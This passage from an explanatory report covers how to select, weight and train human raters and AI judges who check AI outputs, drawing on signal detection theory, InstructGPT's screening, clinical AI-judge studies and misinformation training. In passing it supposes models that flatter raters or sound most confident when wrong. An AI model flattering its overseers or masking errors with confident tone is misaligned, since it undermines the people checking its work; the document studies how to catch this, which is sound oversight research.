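The company should also give the test to practising doctors and to people with no medical training. If the two groups score the same, the answers may be too easy to judge, or spotting these faults may not require medical knowledge. Professional fingerprint examiners did extremely well on a commercial proficiency test, but researchers later found that people with no experience could also solve many of the cases.

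Giving every candidate the same answers to rate makes comparison fair, but those answers can easily leak. Drawing answers at random from a large pool reduces that risk, but some candidates will get easier answers by chance. In simulations by Robson and colleagues, two groups had equal ability, but one got three very easy items out of 24. That alone often produced a statistically significant difference between the groups.

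The company should also score each type of fault separately. With ten wrong answers of each type, someone who catches six of one type could have a true hit rate from about 30% to 85%, so only large gaps can be detected from these scores. A company that cares most about overdoses should include more wrong answers of that type.

Raters who pass may become careless later, so the company should keep testing them. If a rater judges 200 answers a day and ten of them have known verdicts, two working weeks provide another 100 test items. The company can also show a rater the same answer twice, some days apart, to see whether the verdict changes. This measures only consistency, so a rater who approves everything would still get a perfect score.

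The pass mark should apply to $d'$ or AUC, since instructions may be enough to correct a threshold.

### How companies have chosen raters

OpenAI used part of this design for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its researchers screened contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI in four ways:

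- They asked candidates to flag sensitive text, and compared the flags with their own.
- They asked candidates to rank several model outputs, and compared the rankings with their own.
- They had candidates write replies to delicate prompts, and scored the replies from 1 to 7.
- They asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

The researchers then chose people subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average score of 6 for the written replies.

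This tested people on the work itself, which a degree does not do. But a single agreement figure combines how well someone distinguishes sensitive items from others with how readily they flag anything. If fewer than a quarter of the items were sensitive, someone who flagged nothing would have passed the first cut-off. Agreement was also measured against the researchers' own judgements.

The market for raters has since moved towards professionals. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruiting lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists for AI companies, at rates that can reach $150 an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Applicants take an AI-run interview tailored to their field, which Mercor's staff then review. Contrary Research's profile of the company describes these interviews as 20-minute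 structured video assessments.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one applicant's experience. An AI interviewer asked Katya, a writer who had lost work to AI, specific questions about her résumé. Her job offer required a background check and monitoring software. She wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria, which other workers would later review. When that project ended abruptly, Mercor offered her another, judging whether a chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone with people who seemed to be practising their English. The training call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

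An interview can show that someone knows their field, and later review can catch poor work, but neither directly measures how often the person accepts a bad output or rejects a good one. Platforms may measure these error rates for particular projects without publishing the results. Publicly, they vouch for their raters mainly by citing credentials, which are a weak guide to performance.

### Turning verdicts into evidence

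Developers have usually given every rater's choices equal weight. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that several well-known training projects treated all their feedback as if it came from one person, although raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

Bayes' rule gives a better method. Start with the log-odds that an output is bad, which is the logarithm of the chance that it is bad divided by the chance that it is good. Each verdict then adds a fixed amount:

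$$\text{a rejection adds } \ln\frac{H}{F}, \qquad \text{an acceptance adds } \ln\frac{1-H}{1-F},$$

where $H$ is the rater's hit rate and $F$ their false-alarm rate.

| Rater | $H$ | $F$ | A rejection adds | An acceptance adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | +1.79 | −0.81 |
| B | 90% | 40% | +0.81 | −1.79 |
| Rejects 30% of everything | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Approves almost everything | 13.6% | 1% | +2.61 | −0.14 |

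Rater A seldom rejects anything, so a rejection from A counts for more than twice as much as one from B. If A rejects an output and B accepts it, the two verdicts cancel exactly. The last row uses the hit rate from Anthropic's coding study and an assumed false-alarm rate of 1%. Approval from a rater with these rates is almost no evidence that an output is good, but rejection is strong evidence that it is bad.

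When 5% of outputs are bad, the log-odds that an output is bad start at $\ln(0.05/0.95)$, or −2.94. A rejection from A raises them to −1.15, or a 24% chance. If B also rejects the output, the chance rises to about 42%. Adding the two increases in log-odds is correct only if A's and B's mistakes are unrelated. Otherwise, the second rejection adds less.

A company can therefore correct for a known bias after the raters have finished, but not for an inability to tell good outputs from bad, because the person who rejects 30% of everything has a weight of zero whatever they decide. Correcting for bias changes what the company concludes from A's acceptances, but someone has to review them again to find the 40% of bad outputs that A accepted.

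The same formula can include a rater's confidence. For the rater who sorted 200 outputs into "reject", "unsure" and "accept" piles, those answers are worth +1.79, 0 and −1.79. If the company had counted "unsure" as acceptance, "unsure" and "accept" would both have been worth −0.81, which understates the firm acceptances and overstates the doubtful ones. Habitual overconfidence doesn't matter, because the weights are based on how this rater's confident answers turned out.

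UK AISI distinguishes two ways to weight judgements by confidence. A developer could give less weight to a rater's hesitant choices, or to all choices from a rater whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. The evidence so far supports learning the weights from each rater's record, because people solving problems with a chatbot were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

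Short tests make all these weights unreliable. If a rater catches 60% of bad outputs and raises one false alarm on 20 good ones, a rejection has a weight of +2.48. With four false alarms, the weight is +1.10, and luck could easily account for the difference. The company should keep a new rater's weights close to the group's average until it has more data.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

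A company can sometimes estimate the weights without known answers, using raters' agreement with one another. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how. The method starts by treating the majority verdict on each output as correct, and from those verdicts it estimates the base rate of bad outputs and each rater's hit and false-alarm rates. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is bad, re-estimates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

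A simple case shows why this isn't as circular as it sounds. Suppose three raters are each equally accurate on good and bad outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated. If raters 1 and 2 are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of outputs on which they agree, $A_{12}$, satisfies

$$2A_{12}-1 = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

Each of the other pairs gives a similar equation, and together they give

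$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of outputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the equations give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% without an answer key. Two raters wouldn't be enough, because there would be one equation and two unknowns. We also have to assume that the raters are better than guessing, since accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates.

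The method gives wrong estimates if raters share misconceptions. If the true accuracies are still 90%, 80% and 70%, but raters 2 and 3 make many of the same mistakes and so agree on 82% of outputs, the equations give rater 1 an accuracy of 74%, rater 2 99% and rater 3 83%. The best rater now appears to be the worst, and the company would give the most weight to rater 2, who is wrong a fifth of the time.

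The company can guard against this by mixing in outputs with known verdicts. If rater 2 scores 80% on those but 99% by the formula, the company knows that the raters' errors are related.

### Seed questions for experts

Raters sometimes have to estimate something, such as how likely a plan is to injure someone, instead of giving a verdict. Roger Cooke's method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives experts "seed questions" whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives three values, chosen so that they think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.

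Cooke then calculates how surprising the results would be if the expert's stated chances were right. On ten seed questions, the truth should fall outside the range about once. If it never does, and the answers split evenly around the expert's middle values, the calibration score is about 0.55. If the truth falls below the range twice and above it twice, the score is about 0.10. To stop experts from earning a high weight with very wide ranges, Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ones. The product is the expert's weight, but anyone with a calibration score below a chosen cut-off gets a weight of zero.

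In this example, the first expert would get more than five times as much weight as the second if their ranges were equally narrow. Seniority and reputation don't affect the weights, which is an advantage because they predicted accuracy poorly in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues. But ten seed questions are again very few, and the weights are useful only if skill on them carries over to the real question. A toxicologist might be well calibrated about common medicines but overconfident about a new compound.

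### Choosing whom to ask

Instead of weighting judgements it has already paid for, a company could choose which rater to ask about each output. Freedman and colleagues treat this as a planning problem in which an AI system repeatedly either acts on what it has learned or asks a "teacher", a person who compares two options. Teachers differ in reliability and cost. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, except that the teacher's reliability, $\beta$, multiplies the difference between the two options' true values, so a teacher with $\beta=0$ chooses at random.

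They tested the method on a simulated system that recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are relevant. Planning both when to ask and which professor to ask did better than asking on a fixed schedule, and better than planning only when to ask and picking the professor at random.

The setup probably exaggerates the benefit. The professors' reliabilities were 0, 0.01 and 50, and the fixed schedule always used the professor at 0.01. In the paper's example, that professor would prefer the most relevant kind of paper to the least relevant only 52% of the time, while the professor at 50 would almost never be wrong. Being able to choose among professors is bound to help when two of the three are nearly useless, and a company's raters will seldom differ that much.

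Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less reliable teacher can sometimes be more informative. Suppose one reply is better than another by either 0.5 or 2 points. A teacher with a $\beta$ of 50 (a higher $\beta$ means more reliable choices) prefers the better reply practically every time either way, so the answers don't show how large the gap is. A teacher with a $\beta$ of 1 prefers it 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the size of the gap can be estimated from repeated answers. A developer who needs to know how much better a reply is could therefore learn from how often people choose the worse one.

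That holds only if mistakes become more common as the options get closer. A rater who falls for flattery may confidently prefer a much worse reply, and this model would infer that the flattering reply was much better. Barnett and colleagues also assume each teacher's reliability is known in advance. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it, but they assume all the teachers want the same thing.

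When a company only has to approve or reject an output, it can follow a simpler rule and ask another rater only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose 5% of outputs are bad, and accepting a bad output is as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one. The company should then accept any output that is more likely good than bad. Even if A and B both reject an output, the chance that it is bad is only 42%, so the company should accept it anyway, and paying B for a second opinion is a waste of money. If accepting a bad output is much worse than rejecting a good one, the second opinion can be worth paying for.

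### One expert or three ordinary raters?

A company could pay one expert with a $d'$ of 1.5 or three less skilled people with a $d'$ of 1 each. If it averages the three people's graded impressions, the difference between good and bad outputs stays the same, but some of the random variation cancels out. For $n$ equally good raters,

$$d'_{\text{panel}} = d'\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two raters' impressions of outputs that are equally good. Zero means their errors are unrelated.

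The three raters together reach $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, and beat the expert if their errors are uncorrelated, but they reach only 1.29 and do worse than the expert if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. They match the expert at a correlation of about 0.17. At 0.4, it would take 14 such raters to beat the expert, and an unlimited number would reach only 1.58.

The formula also requires graded ratings, because an accept-or-reject vote doesn't distinguish a firm objection from a slight doubt. If three independent raters with neutral thresholds vote this way and the majority wins, the panel's $d'$ is about 1.50, which only equals the expert's.

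A panel should include people who know different things, to keep the correlation between its raters, $r$, low. One can measure $r$ on outputs with known verdicts before hiring thirteen more people.

#### Six AI judges and one set of medical records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) shows that a panel of AI judges can add little when its members make the same errors. Ghafouri copied correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and introduced one fault into each copy, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models judged the 416 faulty records and the correct originals. Each judge's score was the share of faulty records it flagged minus the share of originals it flagged.

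The best judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored about 0.85. If six judges this good had made unrelated mistakes, the panel would have been almost perfect, so Ghafouri concludes that their errors largely overlapped. Repeated verdicts agreed 93.4% of the time, but the judges often repeated the same mistakes.

Voting even made one kind of error harder to catch. When an agent misreported a value from the patient's record, the average judge noticed 49% of the time, but a majority noticed in only 35% of cases. If most of the panel misses a fault, the vote overrules the few who saw it. Of 40 reviewed verdicts that had wrongly called a record safe, nine came with an explanation in which the judge mentioned the contradiction but still approved the record, so part of the problem was what the judges counted as unsafe.

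Adding a different kind of checker, a program that followed fixed rules, helped more. A majority of the judges caught 87% of the faults and the program caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The program found every skipped laboratory check and none of the wrong medical codes, while a majority of the judges found every wrong code. The combination may do worse in practice, because Ghafouri used only originals that had already passed the program's rules, so the program couldn't raise a false alarm.

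Medical tuning didn't help either. MedGemma, a medically tuned version of the general-purpose model Gemma 3, scored 0.73 against Gemma 3's 0.81. Both flagged about 3% of the correct records, so a difference in strictness doesn't explain the gap. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges caught all nine, which is a good reason to score each type of fault separately.

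This evidence comes from one pair of models and includes no doctors. It may not apply to doctors, because extra training on medical text can weaken a model's other abilities, while medical school doesn't usually make people worse at comparing two numbers. But checking whether an agent copied a value correctly depends more on careful comparison than on medical knowledge, so a hospital could also choose the wrong human reviewers if it tests only their medical knowledge.

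### Cheating, luck and help from a chatbot

A test that decides who gets paid will attract people who want to beat it. Questions leak, and retakes give people more chances to pass by luck. If the pass mark is 50 out of 80 two-choice questions, about 1.7% of people who guess will pass, and with three attempts about 5% will. A platform with tens of thousands of applicants could let in hundreds of guessers. It should limit retakes, replace questions regularly and give new raters' judgements little weight until their answers to hidden test items confirm their scores.

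Applicants who use a chatbot are a more serious problem. Peh and colleagues gave a current model drafts with planted errors, along with the sources needed to check them, and it corrected every error in all 15 runs. An applicant at home could paste in the same material and get an excellent score without reading it. In *Mercor Killed the Take-Home Test. It Didn't Solve Interviewing*, Flanagan (2026) describes how Mercor moved from take-home tasks that AI can complete back to whiteboard interviews, apparently for its own engineering jobs. Flanagan objects that these interviews partly test composure in front of a stranger.

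The company can run its test questions through a chatbot first. If the chatbot passes a share $c$ of them, people who can't do the task can pass that share by using it. Peh and colleagues calculate that the test then needs $(1+c)/(1-c)$ times as many questions to be equally precise for people whose ability matches the questions' difficulty, or three times as many when $c$ is one half. Each question needs many trial runs, because a chatbot that fails it five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 45%. It takes 29 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 10%.

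These trials should include more than simple copying. In Peh and colleagues' design, ten of the 16 questions seemed safe against someone who pastes the task into an AI and submits its reply. Only three of those ten remained safe in every condition when the researchers tried the strongest low-effort strategies. They therefore switch the AI off after some tasks and ask candidates about the work they have just submitted. A rater could likewise be asked to explain, without help, where the fault in the answer was.

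The selection test should ban chatbots only if raters will work without them. If raters will have a chatbot on the job, the test should provide the same one and measure which problems each person catches that the chatbot misses. A rater who adds nothing to the chatbot's verdict costs money but contributes no evidence, even with a very high $d'$. Such raters will also share the chatbot's mistakes, so a panel of them would be little better than one.

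### Whose values pass the test?

Screening raters for agreement can select for their values as well as their skill. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters partly for agreement with its researchers about what was sensitive and which replies were better. Among the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About 90% had a university degree, and none was 65 or older. Because of the screening, the raters' views may have varied less than their nationalities suggest.

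While collecting training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Someone who instinctively favoured truthfulness and harmlessness might therefore have seemed a poor judge during data collection.

Weighting can narrow the range of views further. Dawid and Skene's method doesn't distinguish a rater who is often mistaken from one who consistently disagrees with the majority about what is offensive, so it may give both a low weight. The majority's view then counts for even more than it would in a simple vote. Cooke's method avoids this only when the questions are about facts.

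One remedy is to identify, before hiring anyone, which questions have answers that a test could use. Whether a dose is lethal is one example, and a company can fairly require every rater of medical advice to get such questions right and weight the raters by how well they do. For questions that may have no such answer, such as whether a joke about a religion is acceptable, the company could choose raters to represent the people the chatbot will affect, count them equally within each group, and report how the groups differ. It would still have to decide what the chatbot should do when the groups disagree, because qualification test scores can't settle that.

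## Can raters be trained to discriminate better?

In the studies described earlier, neither longer experience with a client nor a small bonus clearly improved raters. Training might do better, but only if it raises $d'$ instead of making raters reject more of everything.

### Half an hour with intelligence analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a 30-minute class on spotting AI-generated images. In 2024, each of 32 US government intelligence analysts judged 40 images as real or AI-generated, took the class, and then judged another 40. The class covered five kinds of giveaway: impossible anatomy, odd styling such as waxy skin, objects that couldn't work, violations of physics, and cultural mistakes.

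If calling an AI-generated image "AI" counts as a hit, $d'$ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003) and $c$ fell by 0.12 (p = 0.230). The class therefore seems to have improved discrimination, while the slightly greater tendency to answer "AI" could be due to chance.

The slides showed 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which might have taught the analysts to call too many images AI-generated. To prevent this, the trainers chose real images with flaws, such as compression marks. With 32 people, the true change in response bias ($c$) could be from about −0.3 to +0.1, so the analysts may have become somewhat more inclined to call any image AI-generated, as well as better at telling the two kinds apart.

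Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because of a 14-point gain on real images. Both figures seem to come from a mistake in the analysis. Half the analysts saw image set A before the class and set B after it, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. The paper's regression gives these averages:

| Images | Accuracy before the class | Accuracy after the class |
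|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

On the same images, the gain was 5 or 6 points. The 9-point figure is the difference between the two groups' gains. One group went from 68% on set B to 78% on set A, and the other from 72% on set A to 73% on set B. Subtracting one gain from the other removes the effect the class had on both groups and leaves mostly the effect of set A being easier. Comparing scores on the same images instead gives a gain of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones, which fits the reported changes in $d'$ and $c$.

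Some of that gain may also come from practice, because no group took the second test without the class.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to judging AI behaviour. The analysts learned to recognise machine-made images, not bad ones, and the giveaways came from 2024 image generators. The method of showing people many labelled examples of each kind of fault may still carry over. Chatbot raters could be shown invented references, flattery and evasive answers, mixed with good answers that look suspicious.

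### Games that made people suspicious

*Bad News* is an online game in which the player runs a fake-news business and learns six manipulation techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!* When the true and fake headlines were comparable, the games didn't help people tell them apart. Players mainly became more likely to call any headline false.

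*Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham) reports effect sizes as Cohen's $d$, the change measured in standard deviations, not as $d'$. Among 1,216 players in one experiment, suspicion rose by 0.37 and discrimination by 0.02. In a smaller experiment, they rose by 1.40 and 0.12.

One study of 1,002 people in India did find a clear gain in discrimination (0.45). But all the participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not change significantly either.

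Supporters of these methods disagree. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) combined 33 experiments covering 37,025 people and concluded that both games and videos improve discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all the data come from the research group's own studies. If the fake headlines in those studies were unrealistically easy to spot, for example, adding more of the same studies wouldn't correct the problem.

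Many of the experiments on *Bad News* also used only two or three true headlines, too few to estimate false alarms well. A small gain in discrimination is plausible, but the early results looked better than they were because they focused on fake news.

Feedback after the game may help more. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), 191 people played *Bad News* and then rated 12 headlines. After each headline, half of them learned whether they had been right and which technique it used. A week later, this group's ratings had fallen by 0.56 standard deviations more than the other group's for fake headlines and risen by 1.03 more for real ones, whereas suspicion alone would have lowered both.

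However, the feedback praised only ratings near the ends of the scale, so people may have learned to give more extreme ratings. That would widen the gap between their ratings of real and fake items without improving how well they ranked them. When Leder and colleagues added feedback to the public version of the game, discrimination among players who received it rose by a Cohen's $d$ of only 0.06. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) found that practice with feedback on news headlines did not improve discrimination in an experiment with 282 people.

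### Correcting a misleading cue

Training has worked better with AI-generated faces, perhaps because people start out worse than chance. They call AI faces real more often than they call real faces real, so their $d'$ is negative. They must be noticing some difference but taking it as evidence for the wrong answer.

*DISCERN-AI*, a training programme from the University of Southampton, teaches people to tell AI-generated faces from real ones. Trainees learn that perfectly polished images are more likely to be AI than quirky ones. According to the university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), they also learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help. They practise by guessing whether each face is real or AI, and then learn the answer. In four experiments with 661 people, *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* found that untrained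 people did worse than chance and trained people did better than chance.

Some chatbot raters may have a similar problem. If they take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, and a model has learned to sound most confident when it is wrong, telling them to ignore tone could quickly improve their judgments. This is only a guess based on the results on faces, but a company could test it in an afternoon.

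Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared training with selection in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. The training took about five minutes and consisted of a few labelled examples of faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and ten practice faces with feedback. The trained and untrained groups who took the test were different people.

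| Average $d'$ | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Training also moved $c$ from about +0.3 to zero in both groups, so people stopped leaning towards "real". Discrimination improved in a second version of the test too, where people had to pick the AI face from a pair. Accuracy was 64% for trained super-recognisers and 54% for untrained ones, and 48% for trained ordinary participants and 42% for untrained ones.

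### Why a warning about leniency can backfire

Companies have long tried to train managers to rate their staff accurately. An older approach, rater error training, warns them about common mistakes such as leniency (giving scores that are too high). The obvious response is to lower everyone's scores. That makes the ratings less accurate if most of the staff are good, and it doesn't help the manager see who is better than whom.

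Something similar could happen with AI outputs. Suppose a fifth of outputs are bad, and a warning about leniency turns rater A into rater B. Accuracy falls from 84% to 66%, although $d'$ hasn't changed. The change might be worthwhile if misses are very harmful, but the warning contains no information about how much harm each kind of error does. A manager who thinks scores must be more spread out may also invent differences between people, which would make discrimination worse.

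Psychologists proposed frame-of-reference training in the early 1980s as an alternative. The trainer explains what each part of the job involves and what good and bad performance look like, using examples that already have scores. Trainees then score examples themselves, and the trainer explains where and why their scores differ from the standard.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis with over four times as many studies as its 1994 predecessor, found that this training improves accuracy, though some kinds more than others. One of the most improved was Borman's differential accuracy, which is how closely a manager's scores follow the true differences between employees. It is the closest of these measures to discrimination, because lowering everyone's score by one point would leave it unchanged.

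Practice may matter more than explanation. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) studied the parts of the training in *Rater training* separately. Practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Teaching the standard increased agreement among raters but not their accuracy. A company that judged its course by agreement would therefore have credited the teaching instead of the practice.

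Rater training doesn't always work. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar reports a randomised trial that found no significant effect of training among 47 surgeons who assessed trainees' suturing. Surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot, but a trial this small could also have missed a modest benefit.

Frame-of-reference training also can't settle what the standard should be when experts disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about reminders.

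### Using feedback to set a threshold

To correct a rater's threshold, a company first tests them on outputs with known verdicts and shows them their hit and false-alarm rates. It then explains how common bad outputs are in the real job and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. From these, it works out which hit and false-alarm rates would do the least harm at the rater's current $d'$. Finally, it tests the rater again on new outputs.

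Suppose rater A checks 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are bad, and a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. The table compares the effect of improving A's discrimination by 0.36, the same gain as the analysts, with the effect of giving A a better threshold.

| Rater A | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 10% | 2,095 |
| $d'$ rises by 0.36, same threshold | 67% | 7% | about 1,730 |
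| Best threshold, same $d'$ | 97% | 62% | about 750 |
| Both | 97% | 47% | about 620 |

The threshold matters far more here, because A's was badly wrong for the job. Once the threshold is right, the main benefit of better discrimination is that the company discards fewer good outputs.

Two experiments described earlier found that feedback can move a threshold, but people who learn the base rate and how serious each kind of error is usually don't adjust far enough, so A would probably need more than one round. A change in threshold is much easier to detect with the second test than an improvement in discrimination. With 40 bad and 40 good outputs in each test, the change in one person's $d'$ has a standard error of about 0.48, so a gain of 0.36 would be too small to detect. The change in $c$ has a standard error of about 0.24, which is small compared with the 1.6 that A needs to move.

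If raters can also answer "unsure", the company can sometimes skip the training and simply treat those answers as rejections.

### How long do gains last?

The *DISCERN-AI* trainees still did better than chance after 20 days, and the benefit of feedback in Leder and colleagues' experiment lasted at least a week. Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts only on the day of training. Gray and colleagues also tested people straight after training, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. None of these results shows whether raters would still be better after several months.

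Suspicion can also fade. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that *Bad News* players remained more suspicious after 13 weeks in one experiment, but not after nine weeks in another. Participants in the 13-week experiment had taken more tests in between, which may have prolonged the effect.

Even a skill that people remember can become useless when the model changes. *DISCERN-AI* used faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator already replaced by StyleGAN3 at the time of Gray and colleagues' study. A company would need to retest its raters on faults from the new model whenever it changes models.

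These trials provide very little evidence on whether feedback brings people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Kamali and colleagues asked the analysts how confident they were about each image, but don't report whether the match between confidence and accuracy improved after the class. In Leder and colleagues' first experiment, feedback improved people's ratings but didn't change how confident they were that they could identify fake news. If they were overconfident at first, they would have been less so afterwards. But a general question about confidence can't show whether people know which of their answers are wrong.

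### When is training worth more than selection?

If applicants' true $d'$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then hiring the top scorers on a test raises the average by

$$\text{gain} = i \times \sigma \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the test}},$$

where $i$ is 0.80 for hiring the top half and 1.40 for hiring the top fifth. With a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and a test of 40 bad and 40 good outputs, hiring the top half gains about 0.33 and hiring the top fifth about 0.58. The analysts' class gained 0.36, so half an hour of training could be worth about as much as turning away half the applicants. If $\sigma$ is only 0.2, even hiring the top fifth gains just 0.14, and training is clearly the better investment.

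Selecting raters works better than training them when people differ greatly and a short course can't close the gap. Gray and colleagues' super-recognisers scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more face tests, a standard that perhaps one person in fifty could meet. Choosing them raised $d'$ by about 0.5, and five minutes of training raised it by about 0.4 in ordinary people. But the ordinary people were still guessing after training, so an employer would have needed both selection and training to get useful raters.

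Whether training helps also depends on the kind of fault. A trainer could have taken a few seconds to tell the twelve teachers when a cell copies its DNA, and they would then have caught the mistake in the meiosis video, but they would still have missed other mistakes in biology. A company that needs someone to check biology lessons should therefore hire a biologist, then spend half an hour showing them examples of flattery and invented references.
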